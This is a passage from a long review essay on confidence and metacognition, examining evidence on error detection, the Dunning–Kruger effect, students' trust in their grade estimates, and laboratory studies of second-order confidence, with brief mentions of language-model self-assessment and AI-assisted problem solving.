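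The correlation between the signals also limits how many mistakes a person can notice. If a person notices a mistake whenever their confidence falls below 50 per cent, they would notice about 57 per cent of their mistakes when these signals are independent, about 30 per cent when the correlation is 0.6, and none when the signals are identical. A second look that repeats the errors of the first therefore catches few mistakes, however clear it seems.

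It is harder to show that people work this way. Confidence in right answers usually rises as the stimulus gets clearer, while confidence in wrong answers falls. Fleming and Daw show that an observer with a single signal would produce the same pattern, so it does not establish that people sense their mistakes. When a stimulus is clearly moving left, a signal that wrongly indicates "right" will usually be only just above zero, so confidence in the wrong answer will be low even though the observer has not detected the error.

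If people learn from their own answers, their confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better when they state it after choosing than before. Siedlecka and colleagues ran a better test of this in 2016. They showed people a word and asked whether it was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Some participants decided before rating their confidence, while others rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the group that decided first. This supports Fleming and Daw, but people who rate their confidence later also have more time to gather evidence, which could produce the same difference even if they infer nothing from their own answers.

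### What makes confidence less informative

Some evidence guides a person's actions without affecting their confidence. Fleming and Daw cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can answer questions about what is in front of them well above chance, but have little idea whether any particular answer was right. In other cases the evidence does affect confidence but becomes noisier first, perhaps because the person's memory of it fades before they judge how they did.

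In Fleming and Daw's simulations, adding noise to the second signal reduced discrimination without changing performance. Increasing the correlation between the two signals did the same, even when the second signal was no noisier. Either change would lower a person's M-ratio, so a low ratio doesn't show which has occurred. The remedies would differ, since a person with a noisy second signal needs a clearer one, while a person whose two signals are nearly identical needs evidence from somewhere else. The second signal can also be more accurate than the first, which is another way someone's confidence can reflect more information than they used in answering.

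A person can also have good evidence but misjudge how good it is. In the example with independent signals, someone who wrongly believed they were right 95 per cent of the time would report 95 per cent confidence instead of 84 when the second signal was neutral. Such mistaken beliefs mainly affect bias, whereas noise mainly affects discrimination.

Fleming lists other influences on confidence in perceptual judgements, including attention and a tendency to treat evidence for one's choice differently from evidence against it. He also reviews studies in which damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, or temporary disruption of it, changed people's confidence but not their performance. These results are evidence that confidence depends on processing beyond what the task requires, but they don't show that this processing takes the form Fleming and Daw propose.

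### From single answers to a belief about ability

A person who rarely learns whether their answers were right could still estimate their ability by keeping track of how confident they felt. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019) tested whether people do this. In the first experiment, 29 people online switched between two colour-coded tasks. Both involved judging which of two boxes held more dots, but each could be easy or hard, with or without feedback. After 12 trials of each task, participants chose which one would determine their bonus payment, which gave them an incentive to pick the one they had done better at. They also rated their ability at both.

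Participants got 85 per cent right on the easy tasks and 67 per cent on the hard ones, and feedback made no difference to these scores. They chose easy tasks more often than hard ones even without feedback, so they had some sense of how well they were doing. But they judged their performance to be worse when they received no feedback. Given a choice between a hard task with feedback and an easy one without it, they chose the hard task more often, by 28 percentage points, although they had done much better at the easy one.

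Rouault and colleagues describe this as underestimation, but the comparison shows only that people rated themselves lower without feedback than with it, not that they rated themselves lower than their performance justified. People might also have avoided betting on a task where they were unsure of their score, but that would not explain why they gave lower ability ratings as well. A model that treated confidence as an imprecise substitute for feedback predicted a weaker preference for tasks with feedback than participants showed, so part of the effect remains unexplained.

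In the third experiment, 46 new participants rated their confidence after every trial without feedback. The difference in average confidence between the two tasks predicted which one they later chose, and differences in accuracy and speed did not improve the prediction once Rouault and colleagues had accounted for confidence. Participants with higher M-ratios were also more likely to choose the easy task when neither task gave feedback, though the correlation was modest (0.35). People therefore seem to base beliefs about their ability on how well they felt they were doing. If that feeling was wrong, as it was for Koriat's students on questions that most of them got wrong, the broader belief can be wrong too.

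However, a global judgement is not just an average of local ones. *From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions* reports three experiments in which people were more overconfident about single decisions than about their performance over a whole series. Something must therefore correct or dampen local confidence when people form a global estimate. *The future of metacognition research* suggests that people form increasingly stable beliefs about themselves by combining local confidence over longer and longer periods, but adds that nobody yet has a precise model of how the levels are connected.

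This process may help explain why some people remain underconfident despite doing well. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, had 230 people and then a further 278 from the general population play games that tested perception and memory. The games adjusted their difficulty so that everyone got about 71 per cent right. In some rounds, an "auditor" checked occasional answers and told the player whether they were correct. The feedback was true, but the experimenters had the auditor appear more often after right answers in some of these rounds and more often after wrong answers in others.

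Selective feedback had a large effect on how well people thought they had done in a round, but no detectable effect on their actual performance. People's confidence in single answers also predicted how well they thought they had done, and once Katyal and colleagues accounted for that confidence, accuracy again added nothing to the prediction. Selective feedback on the perception game still had a small effect on confidence in single answers early in the next round when that round tested memory instead.

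People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had lower confidence in single answers and lower global estimates. They responded to good and bad feedback much as others did, but feeling very sure of their answers raised their global estimates less than it did for other people. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in five answers and 60 per cent confident in another five. The average is 75 per cent, but if the confident answers count for only half as much as the others, the global estimate is 70 per cent. More answers of the same kind won't correct the estimate, because the person will keep discounting the confident ones.

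That could keep underconfidence going for years, but the study doesn't show that it does. It measured symptoms and learning at about the same time, so anxiety could just as easily cause the discounting as result from it, and most participants were not patients. In the BrainFacts interview *Brain, Think on Thyself*, Fleming describes another pattern that might contribute. More anxious people are slightly underconfident immediately after a decision, and become more so if researchers wait a few seconds before asking how confident they are. He suspects that they spend the time going over what they might have got wrong.

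### The judge or the question

Confidence can be accurate without reflecting any self-knowledge. A student who is sure of easy answers and unsure of hard ones will discriminate well between their right and wrong answers, but may know only which questions people in general find hard. Testing for knowledge of one's own ability requires comparing people on the same question to see whether the more confident ones are more likely to be right. Koriat found that on questions most students got right, those who were right were about 7 points more confident than those who were wrong. On questions most students got wrong, those who were right were about 4 points less confident than those who were wrong. Differences in confidence between students were therefore a better guide to who agreed with the majority than to who knew the answer.

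Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, similarly compared 20 language models on six sets of test questions. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, yes or no, and checked whether models that said yes did better than those that said no. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.04 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared among models of similar ability. It was 0.07 on one set of mathematics problems, where models trained to reason step by step often solved the problem before saying whether they could. In six of seven tests, the average judgement of all the models predicted a particular model's right answers better than its own judgement did, and in the seventh the two were about equal. A model's estimate of difficulty was therefore about as informative about other models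 as about itself. Yes-or-no answers may hide finer differences in confidence, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the most capable. Moran and Whiting also don't count solving the problem as self-knowledge, although a person may well find out whether they can do a sum by trying it.

People have at least some knowledge specifically about themselves. Someone who presses the wrong key on an easy question and realises it at once can't have learned this from the question's difficulty, which would have suggested that they were right. Rouault and colleagues also found signs of self-knowledge in their second experiment, where they varied the number of trials. When neither task gave feedback, participants were more likely to choose the easy task in rounds where they had done especially well on it compared with the hard one, although each task's set difficulty stayed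 the same from round to round. The arrangement of the dots may have made some trials easier than others, so participants could still have been responding partly to difficulty.

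## Whether poor performers know that their self-assessments are poor

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, explained overconfidence by arguing that in many subjects people need the same skills to do well and to judge how well they did. Those who lack the skills carry a "dual burden", because they do badly and cannot tell. For example, a person who doesn't know that a sentence is ungrammatical will write it and then approve it when checking. By contrast, someone who presses the wrong key on an easy question can catch the mistake because they know the right answer.

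People now use "Dunning–Kruger effect" both for this explanation and for the pattern that prompted it, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. Researchers have found the pattern many times and disagree mainly about the explanation.

### Four tests at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar, and then on logic problems with cards. In the humour study, students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In every study, students estimated their percentile rank among their peers, with 50 as average. They also estimated how many questions they had got right, except in the humour study. The table gives the results for the bottom quarter of each group.

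| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Percentile they claimed | Right answers | Right answers they claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The last two columns show that the low scorers misjudged their own work, so underrating other students cannot fully explain why they claimed too high a rank. The top quarter claimed too low a rank, apparently because they assumed that others had found the test as easy as they had. When students from the top quarter of the grammar study came back and marked five other people's tests, they raised their own rank but did not change their estimate of how many answers they had got right. Students from the bottom quarter marked the same five tests less accurately,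 with an average correlation of 0.37 between their marks and the true scores, against 0.66 for the top quarter. They did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better work. There were only 17 students in one group and 19 in the other, but the result supports the claim that people who know grammar better also judge it better.

The card problems tested that claim most directly. In each one, students saw four cards and a rule, such as "any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other," and had to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule. If the cards show A, 7, B and 4, the answer is A and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. A student who thinks that testing a rule means looking for cases that fit it will choose A and 7. Checking the answer won't help, because the student will check it with the same mistaken idea.

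After the test, half the students spent about ten minutes on a training packet that taught them how to solve such problems, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their total again. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, the 19 trained students lowered their average estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, which was close to their actual average, while the 18 untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

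This is good evidence that ignorance can keep people from noticing their mistakes, but it is a special case because all ten problems tested much the same idea. The top quarter got every one right and the bottom quarter got almost none, so a single misunderstanding could lead a student to give ten wrong answers and judge them all correct, just as all ten tosses in Dorst's urn example came from a single coin. An exam in grammar or geography draws on many separate pieces of knowledge, and a student who lacks some of them may be well aware of the gaps.

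Kruger and Dunning also report that poor metacognitive skill accounted for the inflated estimates. They measured that skill by asking students to mark each of their ten answers as right or wrong, then counting how many marks were correct. Untrained students in the bottom quarter scored 3.5. Nearly all their answers were wrong, but they believed that about 6.3 were right, so they could hardly have marked more than 4 correctly. For these students, the measure of skill is almost the same as the overestimate it was supposed to explain.

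Kruger and Dunning argued that people overestimate themselves when they know enough to produce an answer that looks right to them but too little to see that it is wrong. They did not claim that incompetent people are always unaware of their incompetence. A basketball coach can understand the game thoroughly and still know that he cannot dunk, and few people overestimate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

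### Rival explanations

Low scorers would overestimate themselves on average even if everyone judged their own work equally well. One reason is bad luck. The bottom quarter of any test includes students who knew more than their score suggests but guessed badly. Bad luck made even Dorst's perfect judge look overconfident on tests where she scored low. This effect is regression to the mean, and researchers can remove it by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring their self-assessment errors on another.

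Another reason, which that correction doesn't remove, is that people's estimates lean towards what they expected beforehand, as in Moore and Healy's formula. If most people expect to do fairly well, low scorers' estimates will be far too high and high scorers' slightly too low. Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Mueller proposed an explanation of this kind in 2002, combining regression to the mean with people's general belief that they are better than average.

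Kruger and Dunning had already argued that regression to the mean alone would make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. People's general belief that they are above average can explain the difference. Students in the humour study placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average. If all of them had said 66, the bottom quarter would have been 54 points too high and the top quarter only about 22 points too low, even though neither group had more insight than the other.

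Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain the effect by the limits of the scale. In the simplest version of the argument, a student who scores 30 out of 100 can underestimate by at most 30 points but can overestimate by up to 70. This must have mattered for the card problems, where students who averaged 0.3 right answers out of ten had almost no room to guess too low.

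Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, put the dual burden and its main rival into one mathematical model, so that they could compare them. In the model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(θ − β))),

and afterwards believes the answer was right with probability

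(1 − ε)*P* + ε(1 − *P*),

where ε is the chance of being mistaken about a single answer. (The full version also allows for lucky guesses.) The person starts with a belief about their own ability and uses Bayes' rule to revise it in the light of how the answers seemed to go. When ε is near zero, the answers are good evidence and the estimate follows the score. As ε approaches one half, the answers tell the person nothing and the estimate stays where it began.

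If ε is the same for everyone, low scorers still overestimate and high scorers underestimate, and a more optimistic starting belief makes the overestimates larger. The dual-burden account also assumes that ε is higher for people with lower scores. This bends the line relating estimates to scores, and the lowest scorers overestimate by more than they would if ε were the same for everyone.

### What one large exam can settle

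Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, report figures that can help test these explanations. They asked 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their score out of 100 just after a 20-question course quiz. The estimates averaged 78.5 (standard deviation 11.5) and the actual scores averaged 67.8 (standard deviation 16). The correlation between estimates and scores was 0.49.

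The best-fitting line for predicting estimates from scores therefore has a slope of 0.49 × 11.5/16, or about 0.352. On average, students who scored ten points higher gave estimates about three and a half points higher. The bottom quarter scored 46.8, which is 21 points below the average for all students, so the line predicts an average estimate of 78.5 − 0.352 × 21 = 71.1 for them. Their actual average estimate was 71.0.

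Students in the bottom quarter overestimated their performance by 24 points. General optimism and estimates that only weakly follow scores are enough to produce this error, so it is not evidence that low scorers have a special deficit. It does not refute the dual burden either, because ignorance could well be part of the reason students know so little about how they did. The line fitted to estimates and scores describes their weak connection without explaining it. The line was also fitted to the same data it predicts, so the close match shows only that the bottom quarter's average does not depart from the trend.

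The limits of the scale can't explain much here, because students who scored 46.8 had 47 points of room below them and 53 above. Luck may explain more. With 20 questions, chance alone can give a student's score a standard deviation of about 10 points, which would account for about 40 per cent of the variance in the class. If so, the bottom quarter would average about 8 points more over many similar quizzes than they scored on this one. Up to 8 of the 24 points could therefore be bad luck that students couldn't be expected to notice.

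The spread of students' self-assessment errors is more revealing than their average size. If poor performers have less information for judging their own performance, as the dual burden implies, their errors should vary more from student to student. The effect sizes that Coutinho and colleagues report fit this prediction, implying a standard deviation of about 13 points for errors in the bottom quarter and 8 in the top, although scores in the bottom quarter were also more spread out, and students near the top had little room to overestimate.

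How optimistic a class is overall determines which students look unaware. In Händel and Fritzsche (2015), *Unskilled but subjectively aware*, 196 German students estimated their results after an educational psychology exam. Nederhand and colleagues collected the same kind of estimate from 251 Dutch university students. The table shows the average error in each group, with the Dutch grades multiplied by ten to make the scales similar.

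| | All students | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coutinho and colleagues | +10.7 | +24.1 | −2.6 |
| Händel and Fritzsche | −3.2 | +8.8 | −11.8 |
| Nederhand and colleagues | −6.7 | +3.7 | −17.0 |

The average error falls by 27 points from the bottom quarter to the top in one study and by 21 in each of the others. The drop is similar across the studies, but the Dutch students were pessimistic as a group, so the best of them had the least accurate self-assessments. The kind of estimate also matters. Nederhand and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hartwig and Dunlosky that found the classic pattern when students ranked themselves against others but not when they estimated their own scores.

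### Do low scorers judge their answers less well?

Jansen and colleagues tested whether the line bends as the dual burden predicts. They recruited about 3,500 people online for each of two tests, which used the closest versions they could obtain of the original grammar and logic questions. They needed so many people because the two versions of their model differ most at extreme scores, which few people get. The difference doesn't show up at all in averages for each quarter of the participants, so the straight line through the quiz results is compatible with a slight bend.

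In both studies, the model fitted better when it allowed low scorers to be worse at judging single answers, and statistical tests left little doubt about this. The improvement was small, reducing the squared error of the model's predictions by about 1 per cent for grammar and 1.6 per cent for logic. The best-fitting ε, the model's estimate of the chance of misjudging an answer, fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with all of them right in the grammar study, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in the logic study. These values suggest that low scorers learned somewhat less than others from how their answers seemed to go, and that nobody learned much. They don't directly measure how often people misjudge an answer, because a change in how firmly people hold their starting belief would produce similar curves.

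McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, directly measured how well people judged their individual answers. They had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, and then 90 more, rating their confidence after each of these. Because the two sets were separate, bad luck on the first could not produce overestimation on the second. The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated at −0.43 with people's errors about their own score and at −0.57 with their errors about their rank.

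Weaker performers' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Meta-*d′*, which measures how much information confidence ratings contain about accuracy, correlated with performance at 0.66. But the M-ratio, which compares that information with the information people used in answering, did not rise with performance. Weaker performers had less information but used it as well as stronger performers did. They were also less confident on average.

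McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the dual burden. They have good evidence against its stronger form, in which unskilled people are also bad at examining whatever knowledge they have. A weaker form still holds, because people who know less about the puzzles are less able to tell which of their answers are wrong. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning describe in their grammar example.

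McIntosh and colleagues argue that poor insight does not cause the overestimates. In their statistical analysis, performance accounted for the link between low skill and overestimation, while the measures of metacognition had a weak effect in the opposite direction. But an overestimate is the estimate minus the score, so a low score produces one unless the estimate falls with it. The analysis does not explain why people's estimates fall so little when their scores are low.

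The pattern can also change when people work with an AI assistant. Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave people logic problems like those in American law school admission tests, to solve with or without an assistant. Koch (2026) summarises their two studies, of 246 and 452 people, in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. Koch reports that in the first study, people with the assistant scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4. Low scorers no longer overestimated themselves much more than high scorers did. Koch's explanation is that people judged themselves by the quality of what the assistant helped them produce, which was high for everyone. Another possible explanation is that the assistant brought scores closer together, so low scorers fell less far below an expectation that everyone shared.

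### How far students trust their estimates

An inflated estimate does less harm to a student who doubts it. Miller and Geraci (2011) asked students to predict an exam grade and then rate their confidence in the prediction on a five-point scale. As Händel and Fritzsche recount, low performers overestimated their grades but were less confident in their predictions than high performers were. Miller and Geraci took this as a sign that low performers were somewhat aware of how unreliable their predictions were.

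Händel and Fritzsche found the same difference in trust when their 196 students made their estimates after the exam. They reached the same conclusion and put it in their paper's title, but their figures for each quarter of the class make that conclusion less convincing.

| Quarter of the class | Average size of error, in points | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 14.5 | 3.00 |
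| Second | 9.1 | 3.04 |
| Third | 11.6 | 3.20 |
| Top | 12.0 | 3.43 |

Students in the second quarter made the smallest errors, yet they trusted their estimates almost as little as the bottom quarter did. The top quarter made larger errors but trusted their estimates the most. The differences in error were too small to be statistically reliable, but trust clearly followed the students' scores more closely than it followed the accuracy of their estimates.

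Low scorers can have good reason to distrust their estimates of their scores without suspecting that they have overestimated. Suppose one student is 95 per cent sure of each of 20 answers, another is 70 per cent sure of each, and both levels of confidence are accurate. Chance will typically move the first student's total by about 5 points out of 100 and the second's by about 10. Someone who guessed a good deal should therefore be less certain of the total, but has no reason from the guessing alone to think the estimate is too high rather than too low. Händel and Fritzsche acknowledge that their ratings do not show which way low performers thought they might be wrong.

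Researchers also cannot tell whether a rating of 3 is low enough, because the points on a five-point scale have no fixed meaning. They can use the ratings to compare how much different groups trust their estimates, but not to check whether that trust is justified. If students instead gave the probability that their estimate was within five points of their score, researchers could compare those probabilities with how often the estimates were that close.

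### Knowing which estimates are wrong

A group can trust their estimates less on average even if none of them know which of their estimates are wrong. For example, two students who both score 45 might estimate their scores at 50 and 80. If they have any insight into their estimates, the second should trust theirs less. The average for all low scorers can't show whether this happens. That requires comparing low scorers with each other, just as measuring discrimination requires comparing a person's right and wrong answers.

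In 2018, Fritzsche and colleagues reanalysed Händel and Fritzsche's data. According to Coutinho and colleagues, the reanalysis showed that low performers' trust in their self-assessments did not vary significantly with how accurate those assessments were. Nederhand and colleagues describe it as showing that low performers tend to give low ratings in general.

In a second study, Händel and Fritzsche asked 115 students to say after each question whether they thought their answer was right and how confident they were in that judgment.

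| The student's verdict | The verdict was correct | The verdict was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "My answer is right" | 3.78 | 3.48 |
| "My answer is wrong" | 3.02 | 2.91 |

Students' trust in their verdicts depended far more on whether the verdict was favourable than on whether it was correct. They trusted a mistaken belief that they were right more than a correct belief that they were wrong. If trust simply reflected accuracy, both figures in the middle column would be higher than both in the last. Weighted by how often each case occurred, average trust was about 3.6 for favourable verdicts and 3.0 for unfavourable ones, compared with 3.5 for correct verdicts and 3.3 for mistaken ones.

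This may be because, as Händel and Fritzsche point out, a student who was certain that an answer was wrong could have chosen another, so the answers that students still thought wrong were mostly ones they were unsure about. They also suggest wishful thinking as a cause. Whatever the cause, the students had some knowledge of their mistakes, because when they judged an answer to be right, they were less sure of that judgment if the answer was wrong. But this is much the same as the ordinary discrimination between right and wrong answers found in studies of confidence, since being very sure that an answer is right is the same as being very confident in it.

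Nederhand and colleagues compared how much students trusted their estimates with the size of their errors. Among the university students, those with larger errors trusted their estimates less. The correlation of −0.20 was real but weak, with trust accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in error. Among 302 secondary school students, trust and error were not reliably related in French, German or mathematics. Nederhand and colleagues infer that university students have some awareness of how accurate their estimates are and that younger students are still developing it.

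The university students may instead have simply trusted higher estimates more. Most of them underestimated their grades, so higher estimates were usually closer to the truth, and this habit would make the group look aware of its errors even if no student could sense which estimates were wrong. The secondary students underestimated only slightly in French and mathematics and overestimated in German, so the same habit would produce little connection between trust and accuracy there, or the opposite one. Nederhand and colleagues do not report how trust varied with the estimate, so their results do not show which explanation is right. Some of the results count against this one, since average trust hardly differed between the quarters of the university class, although the top quarter's estimates were more than a grade point higher than the bottom quarter's.

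### When students trust higher estimates more

Coutinho and colleagues compared students' trust in their estimates with the size of their errors within each quarter of the class. In the top quarter, students with larger errors trusted their estimates less (correlation −0.33), while in the bottom quarter, those with larger errors trusted their estimates more (0.25). The second quarter resembled the bottom, and the third showed no relationship. Coutinho and colleagues take this as evidence that low performers do not know their estimates are biased. They suggest that these students rely on misleading cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, but did not measure which cues the students used.

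In all four quarters, however, students trusted their estimates more when the estimates were higher. The correlations, from the bottom quarter to the top, were 0.35, 0.19, 0.54 and 0.67. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter overestimated, so a higher estimate was usually a worse one. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.77 between these students' estimates and their errors. If their trust depended only on the estimate, it should correlate with their errors at 0.35 × 0.77, or 0.27. Coutinho and colleagues found almost exactly that correlation, so the link between trust and estimate is enough to explain the bottom quarter's result.

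The same habit helps explain the reversal among high scorers. They underestimated slightly more often than they overestimated, so their higher estimates tended to be more accurate. If their errors followed a bell curve, trust that depended only on the estimate would have a correlation of about −0.2 with error. The observed correlation of −0.33 is somewhat stronger, but with 133 students the difference could be due to chance.

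The third quarter fits less well. These students overestimated by 5.9 points on average, so by the same reasoning their trust in their estimates should have correlated with their errors at about 0.3. Coutinho and colleagues found no such relationship. Perhaps a few students badly underestimated their scores and had little trust in their estimates, which would cancel the trend. Or perhaps students who knew more of the material had some sense of when they were overestimating. A plot of trust against both the estimate and the score would help distinguish these explanations.

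So the contrast between the top and bottom quarters is weak evidence that low scorers judge their estimates by a different or worse method. Of the two students who scored 45, the one who estimated 80 would be expected to rate their trust in their estimate about 0.8 points higher on the five-point scale than the one who estimated 50. The bottom quarter as a whole trusted their estimates less than the upper half of the class did, so a teacher could use low trust as a rough sign that a student was struggling. Low trust would not help the teacher find the struggling students who most overestimated how well they had done.

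## Confidence in one's own confidence: laboratory experiments

Students estimate their grade once per exam, so exam studies can only compare how much different students trust their estimates, and some students may trust an estimate more just because it is high. In a laboratory, one person can rate their confidence on hundreds of questions of similar difficulty. Researchers can then check whether the ratings that person trusts are more accurate than the ones they doubt.

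### Choosing between two ratings

Recht and colleagues tested 12 people with experience of such experiments, including three co-authors. In each of 800 trials, participants saw two striped patches for half a second, said which had the wider stripes, and rated their confidence in that answer as high or low. After every second trial, they made a second-order judgement by choosing which of their last two confidence ratings better reflected how well they had done. They then rated their confidence in that choice, again as high or low.

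To explain the task, Recht and colleagues described an observer who guesses on one trial and gives low confidence, then gives high confidence on the next without being very sure it is deserved. The observer should choose the low rating, because it is probably the better of the two.

The 12 observers gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time, and they were right more often when their confidence was high. This difference was larger for the ratings they chose than for the ones they declined, so they had some idea which ratings to trust. The contrast between chosen and declined ratings was larger when they were confident in the choice. Every observer sometimes chose a low-confidence rating over a high-confidence one, on 34 per cent of trials on average, so they were not just picking the answer they felt surest of.

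To see how good these judgements were, Recht and colleagues compared each observer with an ideal one who has the same eyesight but loses no information after answering. Suppose the ideal observer gives high confidence whenever the evidence for its answer is above 1. It then gives low confidence on a trial where the evidence is 0.2 and high confidence on the next, where it is 1.1. The first value is 0.8 below the threshold and the second is only 0.1 above it, so the ideal observer trusts the low rating more. Its confidence in that choice depends on the difference between the two distances, which is 0.7.

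Even the ideal observer does worse at each higher level, because there is less difference left to detect. Recht and colleagues calculate that, at one further level, distinguishing an ideal observer from one who responds at random could require up to 8,000 trials. Most real observers came close to the ideal in their confidence ratings. On average, they fell further short when choosing between ratings, and further still when rating that choice.

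Some observers came closer to ideal performance at a higher level of judgement than at a lower one. This should not happen if each judgement only adds noise to the one before. Recht and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of noise. "Perception-like" noise blurs the evidence, so it affects every later judgement. "Decision-like" noise affects only the current response, as when an observer is inconsistent about where high confidence begins.

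The statistical case for this model is weak. On a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, it averaged 1,859, compared with 1,856 for a simpler model with the same amount of noise at every level. Another comparison, which allowed for the possibility that the differences between the models were due to chance, gave the model with two kinds of noise a 0.38 probability of being the best of three. A three-way tie would give each model a probability of 0.33.

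A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that some of the noise comes from the task. Ten observers returned and made the judgements in the opposite order, first choosing which of two answers was more likely to be right and then rating their confidence in that choice. The noise estimates from the original experiment predicted their responses best when Recht and colleagues matched choices with choices and ratings with ratings, regardless of level. Comparing two trials from memory is itself difficult, so some of the decline at higher levels may have little to do with people's insight into their own confidence. In another follow-up, the observers gave only answers and confidence ratings. These ratings were about as good as before, so making second-order judgements seems not to have improved or harmed them.

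### Trust or a finer scale

The ideal observer bases all its judgements on the strength of the evidence. It is sure of a "low" confidence rating when the evidence is very weak, and unsure of its rating when the evidence is close to the boundary between "low" and "high". When it judges how much to trust that rating, it only restores detail that the two-point scale left out. Human observers could do the same if they keep that detail, and Recht and colleagues found signs that they do. A model that sorted the evidence into levels needed about 50 of them to explain the observers' responses as well as a model with no such limit.

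Zheng and colleagues tested this possibility online with 36 people, who judged which of two squares contained more dots. In one half of the experiment, participants first rated their confidence as high or low. After answering "high", they indicated whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling, and after answering "low", whether they had no idea or at least an inkling. In the other half, they rated their confidence once, on a scale from 1 to 4.

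Zheng and colleagues treated "absolutely confident" and "no idea" as signs that a person trusted their rating. The equivalent ratings on the four-point scale are 4 and 1, and the ratings people doubted are equivalent to 3 and 2. They calculated one M-ratio for the trusted ratings and another for the doubted ratings.

| | Ratings people trusted (or 1 and 4) | Ratings people doubted (or 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
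| **High or low, then a follow-up question** | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| **One rating from 1 to 4** | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The confidence ratings that people trusted more were more informative, but a plain four-point scale distinguished the more informative ratings equally well. Accuracy and response times followed the same pattern in both halves. Confidence ratings are usually noisier than the answers they describe, and the follow-up question added no more noise than the four-point scale did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single system probably produces both confidence and judgements about confidence, at least in perception.

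The gap between the M-ratios is not strong evidence of second-order judgement, because dividing the ratings this way can produce the gap by itself. Ratings of 1 and 4 are at opposite ends of the scale, so the difference between them separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the difference between the adjacent ratings 2 and 3. In the signal detection model, an observer could get 73 per cent of answers right, use the four ratings equally often, and base them perfectly on the same signal as its answers. Its M-ratio would be about 1.5 for the 1s and 4s and about 0.5 for the 2s and 3s, even though it never judges its own ratings.

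Zheng and colleagues considered whether participants had treated the two questions as a four-point scale. They think this unlikely because the results were similar whether or not participants had already used the four-point scale. But people can combine two questions into one scale without having seen such a scale before, and the wording encourages this. Sherman and Seth (2024) point out in *Knowing that you know that you know?* that people could take the follow-up question as a request to rate their confidence more finely.

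### Picking the extreme rating

Sherman and Seth ran an experiment similar to Recht's with 30 people who had no special experience. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and predicted their grade for each answer, from A to D. After each pair of trials, they chose the trial where the predicted grade better matched how they had done. They chose correctly in 68 per cent of all pairs, and in 60 per cent of the pairs where they had given both answers the same grade.

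Sherman and Seth then asked whether confidence better distinguished correct from incorrect responses on the trials people chose. The area under the Type 2 ROC curve was slightly larger on chosen trials, by 0.04, but the M-ratio was no higher. When they used only pairs with matching grades, the difference in area was no longer statistically reliable, and when they left out all the As and Ds, it disappeared. They conclude that people partly rely on a shortcut, picking the trial with the more extreme rating.

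Removing the As and Ds gives better evidence for this than matching the grades does. Matching reduced the difference only from 0.04 to 0.03, so the difference may have become unreliable mainly because fewer trials were left. The same thing happened when Sherman and Seth reanalysed Recht's data, with the difference falling from 0.05 to 0.04. The participants also had good reason to look for extreme ratings, because the instructions told them to pick an exam if they knew they had done well on it or knew they had not.

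The shortcut cannot explain why participants sometimes chose the trial with the lower grade. Most answers were right, so a lower grade would usually be further from the truth, but in these pairs it was closer on average. Participants must have known something they had not expressed in their grades. Perhaps they gave an answer an A and then realised it was wrong. If so, they had changed their mind about the answer, which is useful but does not require a separate ability to judge confidence.

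People also trust extreme judgements more when they predict their own memory. In a 2005 experiment by Dunlosky and colleagues, participants studied pairs of items, predicted how likely they were to recall each pair later, and rated their confidence in each prediction. They trusted predictions of 0 or 100 per cent more than predictions of 40 or 50. Their predictions were also more accurate after a delay than immediately after studying a pair, and they trusted the delayed ones more. They may have had insight into which predictions were better, or, if the delayed predictions were also more extreme, a habit of trusting extremes could explain the result. Schwartz, Sundelin and Jemstedt (2026) discuss what processes underlie such judgements in *Meta-metacognition*.

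### What one probability leaves out

Trusting the more extreme rating can be sensible. If someone is well calibrated, the expected squared gap between their confidence *c* and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 at 70 per cent confidence and 0.0475 at 95 per cent. If asked which of these two ratings will be closer to the result, they should pick the 95, and they can do so from the numbers alone.

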